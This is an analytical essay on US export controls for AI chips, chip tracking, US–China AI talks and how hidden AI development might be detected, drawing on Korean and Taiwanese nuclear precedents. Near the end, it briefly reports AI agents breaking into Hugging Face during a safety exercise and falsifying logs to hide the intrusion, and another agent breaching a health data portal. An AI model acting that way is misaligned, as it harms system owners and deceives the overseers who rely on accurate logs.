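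| Country | What Washington could withhold | What Washington would put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Chips; weapons | Help against Iran; investment; American companies' data centres |
| Saudi Arabia | Chips, most of them not yet licensed; weapons | Investment; computing for American customers |
| South Korea | Chips; troops and nuclear umbrella | Most high-bandwidth memory; bases close to China |
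| Japan | Chips; troops and nuclear umbrella | Chipmaking machines and chemicals; its most important bases in Asia |
| Netherlands | Chips; American parts for ASML's machines | The only source of the most advanced lithography |
| Taiwan | Weapons; orders from American chip designers | Most production of the most advanced chips |
| Britain | Chips; support for its submarine-launched missiles | Intelligence cooperation; processor designs from Arm |

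Mutual dependence makes a threat to withhold chips less credible, but the two sides are still unequal. Stopping memory sales to American customers would damage two of South Korea's own largest companies. ASML's best machines depend on a light source developed in California. An open fight would harm both sides, and the smaller economy would probably suffer more relative to its size.

Taiwan still needs American weapons, as it did in 1988, but a threat to deny it AI chips would make little sense because its own factories make them. Washington would have to threaten to cut arms sales or TSMC's orders instead, and either would put at risk the factories on which the American AI industry relies. Britain, by contrast, supplies fewer things that Washington could not replace, but it is one of the last countries Washington would want to punish.

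None of the five allies currently faces the licensing that the Gulf states had to overcome. When the Commerce Department upgraded the UAE, it put the country on a similar footing to European states and South Korea. But the allies could become subject to licensing without a new law. A BIS rule of November 2026 added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil and created a way to designate further destinations, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

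Washington already puts pressure on the Netherlands and Japan, but as sellers of chipmaking machines rather than as buyers of AI chips. The Match Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would further restrict the machines that ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* explains that American officials would first negotiate with the allied governments and then impose the controls directly on foreign companies. Complying would be expensive for ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

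The Netherlands is therefore in a position closer to France's in 1975 than to South Korea's, because Washington wants it to forgo a sale rather than a capability. ASML has much more to lose than the French did. On the other hand, the United States had no legal authority over the French company, but the Match Act would claim such authority over ASML.

### Delivered chips and reactor fuel

A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier can stop it by refusing the next delivery. Chips need only electricity and maintenance. A country that already has them can keep using them for years after the United States stops selling it more.

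The country would still fall behind. To use invented numbers, suppose that a tenth of its chips fail each year and that the best chips on sale double in power every two years. After four years without deliveries, the country still has about two-thirds of its chips. A rival that started with the same number and replaced them all with the newest model has about six times as much computing power. That gap would matter greatly to a country trying to train the world's best models, but less to one that wanted to keep running a model it already had.

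Taiwan's used fuel presented a similar difficulty, since refusing new supplies did not affect the rods already in storage. Chipmaking machines would be easier to threaten than chips, because the machines need frequent servicing. An early version of the Match Act would have stopped companies like ASML from sending staff to maintain some machines in China. The current version requires them to get American permission.

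So far Washington has mostly not restricted chips that have already been delivered. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. But the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

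The November rule goes further and requires a licence if a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Humain's plan includes 36 times as many chips (27,000), so renting a small part of such a site to a Chinese company would require a licence. The rule also covers chips installed for another purpose if the operator later rents them out in this way.

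Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this applies in allied countries too, where data centres may have to check who owns their customers. Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence, and may lose future American exports if they don't. Commerce has also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Apparently a few days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

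The rule resembles the veto that the United States claimed over reprocessing fuel from the reactors it supplied, since both restrict what a buyer does with American equipment after delivery. Its legal basis is also doubtful. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover sales of computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it power over them. Seoul accepted the veto in 1975 even though its legal basis was doubtful, and a buyer that needs the next shipment gains little by winning the legal argument.

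### Can anyone find or disable the chips?

Congress may soon require a way to locate exported chips. By early December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and a bill to block sales of advanced chips to China. None of the three was law yet. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to check whether chips had gone to a forbidden country.

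One such mechanism sends a chip a message from a server at a known location and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That would not distinguish Riyadh from Abu Dhabi, roughly 800 kilometres apart, but a server closer to the data centre could narrow the area. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot send it faster than the signal travels. The owner can also disconnect the chip, in which case inspectors learn only that it has stopped replying.

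The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but Foster's account became more believable within weeks, when the company announced its own tracking requirement.

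*Tracking AI Chips*, an independent September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, falls between the two. It concluded that timed messages backed by physical inspections would be the most robust method, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and predicted that the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also found serious shortcomings that it said had received too little attention. It recommended making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after resale.

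Inspections would have to be unpredictable to work well. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer who says she has no legal training, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for, and compares this unfavourably with nuclear inspections. Taiwan's experience of scheduled American visits in the 1970s supports her point.

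Nvidia has acted before the law requires it to. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in early November 2026 the company was asking cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, if they wanted official partner status. A month later it extended the requirement to all foreign "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips, a sixth of the number Humain alone has said it wants to buy. Nvidia also promised physical checks but did not say what would happen to a customer that refused.

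Fleet Intelligence cannot turn a chip off. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia left out a remote "kill switch" so that customers would not fear a hidden means of control. As Eastland describes it, the Chip Security Act would require tracking or inventory checks, but not a means of disabling chips. A kill switch would give Washington a power similar to cutting off reactor fuel, but it would also give foreign buyers a good reason to look for another supplier. An attacker who learned to use it could also shut down data centres in the United States.

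Even perfect tracking would show only that a chip was in Abu Dhabi, not which model it was training. The nuclear equivalent would be counting a country's fuel rods without being able to inspect its laboratories.

### Open-weight models and Chinese suppliers

A country that lost access to American models could still use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable chips can run a copy without asking permission. Chinese companies have published many of the most capable of these models. Once a government has downloaded one, neither Washington nor the developer can take it back.

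A cutoff after delivery would still leave Saudi Arabia with a good deal of useful AI, though not with the best American systems. Even very large open-weight models can usually run on one or two servers with eight high-end chips each. At sixteen chips a copy, the 27,000 chips in Humain's plan could run nearly 1,700 copies at once.

An open-weight model also makes it easier to develop a better one, because engineers can train it further on their own data for much less than starting from scratch would cost. If Washington wanted a partner to stop short of some dangerous capability, it would have to consider both what the partner could build alone and what the partner could add to a published model. Nuclear suppliers never faced this problem on the same scale, because each reprocessing plant had to be physically built.

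But countries that use these models still need chips, and they also come to depend on whoever publishes the next model. A Chinese developer could stop publishing its best models, either by choice or on its government's orders. A Gulf state that wanted to keep up would need either a steady supply of new models from abroad or enough new chips to train its own.

Chinese chips would be a more complete alternative, but China does not seem to have enough good ones to spare. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, buyers in the region spent $2.4 billion on Nvidia's less powerful chips, according to Eastland. American authorities believe Chinese buyers have also obtained billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips through other countries. C4ADS, a non-profit, linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed, which is under investigation and denies wrongdoing. Chinese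 companies would probably not go to such trouble and expense if domestic chips met their needs.

The August 2026 draft letter suggests that Washington worries about Chinese AI much as it once worried about French reactors for South Korea. Park had no French reactors running when Washington confronted him. A Gulf government that feared an American cutoff could avoid ending up in his position by buying some Chinese chips early, even inferior ones, and learning to run its most important services on them.

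## Would the same pressure work on China, and would hidden AI work be found?

The United States has no alliance with China and no troops there to withdraw. China has its own nuclear weapons, so its leaders do not have to wonder, as Park did, whether the Americans would defend them. Washington has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so threatening to cut off the supply would add little pressure.

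### What Washington could still withhold

In December 2025 Trump reopened part of the trade by allowing sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Until then, BIS's default had been to refuse licences. Since January 2026, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026), an American laboratory must test the chips before export, shipments to China cannot exceed half of sales to American customers, and the US government takes 25 percent of the value.

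By 14 July 2026 the US Commerce Department had cleared about a dozen Chinese companies to buy advanced American chips. But that day Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia reported in its second-quarter results that H200 shipments to the region made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

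Esposito and Sergi cite reports that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200 chips for 2026, but that their government would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. Park fought to keep his American reactor, whereas Beijing is discouraging its companies from relying on chips that Washington could withhold.

China cannot yet replace those chips. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though this rests on Huawei's own data. He admits they are slower but says their supply is guaranteed, according to ServerNews. He also says production falls far short of Chinese demand, and expects the world shortage of AI chips to last until 2029 and perhaps longer in China (World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the computing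 power of those Nvidia ships. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. No Chinese company can make it in volume, and the United States bars the South Korean and American producers from selling it to China, as Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) explains.

China therefore still has something to lose. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecasts that Chinese compute will nearly double by the end of 2027, to the equivalent of 8.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. About 65 percent of that compute would come from American-designed chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented abroad.

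Rhodium Group's December 2026 study, *Recursive Self-Denial*, estimates how all the AI compute installed in the United States would compare with all the compute available to Chinese companies under a looser and a stricter US policy. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent American compute through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington would stop H200 sales and act firmly against smuggling and remote access.

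| Policy | American lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The difference between the policies is large if China struggles to make chips and much smaller if it succeeds, so Washington's remaining leverage may last only a few years.

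That leverage is also hard to use as a threat. Park could save the Kori-2 loan by giving up the French plant. Washington has never offered Beijing a comparable choice, because it restricts chips to stay ahead. With its November 2026 rule on rented compute, Washington imposed part of the stricter policy without asking China to limit its AI work. Four days later Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they would face the same controls however they behaved.

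Washington could instead offer more chips in return for limits on Chinese AI. But Beijing is already turning down some of the chips it could get, and the extra chips would strengthen the competitor Washington wanted to slow.

### Who could press Washington?

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, then suspended the new controls for a year under a truce that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on at the end of the month. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended until 9 November 2026 a rule that had extended American export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. China had used its control of rare earths to make the United States suspend a security measure, much as Washington had used a loan against Park.

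Concern about retaliation continued. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In November Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed action against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026)). The September summit extended the truce to 10 January 2027, but the two governments were still negotiating over American complaints of rare-earth shortages (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

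China's leverage has limits too. Washington issued its rule on rented compute on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, but the meeting still went ahead and was warm. So far China's leverage over rare earths seems to have delayed and softened American controls without preventing them. A demand that the United States stop developing its most capable AI would be far larger, and there is no public sign that Beijing has made one. Such a demand would also give Washington a strong reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, which would weaken China's leverage over time.

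American allies could in principle do more damage, because American companies need their factories, machines and memory for new chips. But those allies also rely on American weapons or protection. Park's successors have leverage that he lacked, but using it to force the United States to retreat on AI would risk the alliance he feared losing.

### The dialogue with Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a US–China channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of what it calls super intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council used almost the same words but kept the term AI. The American announcement did not say when the channel would open or which incidents would justify using it.

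Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the talks would cover good practice in testing advanced models and a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides had by then agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other. That is weaker than the September statement, in which they agreed to establish one.

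The other result was an understanding on military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account. The new understanding covers more, but it would be harder to hold either government to it.

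Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents at home, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Nothing agreed so far requires either country to stop any AI work, so there is no commitment to verify. But if the channel opens, officials will get some practice in exchanging facts about what happened inside their own companies, and a stricter agreement would depend on such exchanges.

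### Chips, power and what they hide

Plutonium production needs a reactor, shielded buildings and equipment that few suppliers sell, and the largest AI training runs also need scarce equipment. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the building site, electrical substations and cooling equipment, so a company would struggle to hide such a data centre for long. Its purpose is harder to establish, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, just as a research reactor can serve science or a weapons program.

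Smaller runs can still matter. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. A data centre abroad can rent a Chinese company up to the equivalent of about 750 H100s before the November rule requires a licence. With that many chips, the same training would take roughly

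2,800,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months.

The chips would need only about 1 megawatt, roughly what 800 American homes use. V3 is well behind the best models of 2026, and the calculation leaves out the experiments before the final run. But anyone trying to find secret AI work by looking for large buildings would miss a project of this size.

Better methods also make a fixed limit less useful each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, work that needs 6,000 chips today would need 750 in two years. Nuclear inspectors can build a system around the several kilograms of plutonium that a bomb still needs, but an AI agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would bring many more ordinary data centres under inspection.

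Chip counts are also a poor guide to what a developer can do. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation may leave a trace in the stronger model's usage logs, but it doesn't require an unusual building. Anyone who gets a trained model's file can copy it, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive.

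Renting compute also makes hidden AI work harder to find, because the developer, the owner of the chips and the building may be in three countries. The Institute for Progress expects rented compute to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The November rule is meant to prevent evasion by adding together data centres that share work. But a customer could still run separate experiments with unconnected providers, using companies whose owners are hard to trace.

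The Megaspeed case suggests that finding a suspicious customer may be easier than acting on the lead. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. It blacklisted the company only on 23 November 2026, after press leaks caused a scandal. Rhodium mentions reports that Commerce paused the inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. American officials had a lead for about two years, but commercial interests and the truce with China gave them reasons not to pursue it.

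A single American company designs most AI chips and can keep records of its customers, which for now gives investigators one advantage that nuclear inspectors lacked. That advantage will shrink as China makes more of its own chips. Huawei does not disclose who makes its high-bandwidth memory, so outsiders cannot easily estimate how many chips it could build.

Accidents may expose some hidden AI work. In July 2026 hundreds of agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during what VOA describes as a safety exercise, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A secret project that caused such an accident would leave evidence on someone else's computers. But the victims might not be able to tell who was responsible, and a careful developer could keep its systems off the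 internet.

### Could an insider do what Chang did?

Chang could tell the CIA about computer simulations that no inspector would have found. An employee of an AI company could similarly disclose the purpose of a training run, the results of dangerous tests or the existence of an unannounced model. The leading American developers employ thousands of people, who often move between rivals, so a large secret would be hard to keep.

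The law now protects some whistleblowers at AI companies. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the largest developers may not punish employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report a specific danger of catastrophe to the authorities. These companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who maintained the servers for a hidden run might not qualify for protection. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 covered more workers and more kinds of disclosure. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online channel for anonymous reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act.

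American employees do speak out. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Singh reports that Will DePue, also a former OpenAI employee, said in November 2026 that his research had found that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, several large projects used forbidden equipment without American officials stopping them. But DePue was investigating these companies from outside, and his claim still needs confirmation from someone who worked on the models.

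Laws that protect whistleblowers help a government learn what its own companies are doing. They would not help China check an American promise, because the US would treat an employee who took secrets to Beijing as a spy. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking AI secrets to benefit Chinese companies. Prosecutors said he had copied files to a personal account for about a year. His case shows that one employee can take a lot of secret material, but risks prosecution by doing so.

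An informant in a Chinese laboratory would take a greater risk than Chang did. The CIA first approached him while he was in the United States, and the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid traveling there. China has also broken up American spy networks, and according to the New York Times it killed or imprisoned some twenty CIA sources between 2010 and 2012.

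The Soviet biological weapons program is a useful comparison because a rival ran it secretly in laboratories with a civilian cover. Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Even then, Britain and the United States could not order it closed. They pressed Soviet leaders privately, met denials, and did not get to visit the laboratories until 1991. By contrast, Chang's information led to a shutdown within weeks because Taiwan depended on the United States, which had received it.

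### Are South Korea and Taiwan the right precedents?

The case for learning from these histories is that the work resembles AI development. In both countries scientists described sensitive work as civilian, and officials argued about where research ended and weapons work began. The April 1977 agreement with Taiwan did not clearly separate analysing used fuel from reprocessing it, and the Americans later had to bar the analysis until the two governments agreed on definitions. An agreement on AI would face the same argument, because a company could describe a forbidden training run as a safety test. The histories also help explain why the chip controls have had mixed results. Pressure worked best on governments with no other supplier, and China, like Pakistan, is trying to build what others will not sell it.

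One objection to using South Korea and Taiwan as precedents for China is the difference in power. Washington made demands of two weaker governments while keeping its own nuclear arsenal. China is unlikely to accept a limit on its AI that does not also bind American companies, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The arms agreements of the Cold War are a closer model. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and agreed to check each other by satellite without interference. This did not require either country to depend on the other for protection, because each wanted the other's forces limited.

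That objection seems decisive about pressure. Washington has nothing like Park's reactor loan to use against Beijing, and it has used much of its remaining leverage to stay ahead. The Korean and Taiwanese record is still useful for checking, because it shows which work inspectors can find and which they miss. Governments might enforce a limit on the very largest training runs for some years by counting chips and measuring electricity use. Enforcing a limit on research would depend mostly on insiders, and the Soviet Union broke its promise on biological weapons for about seventeen years before an insider as senior as Pasechnik came forward.
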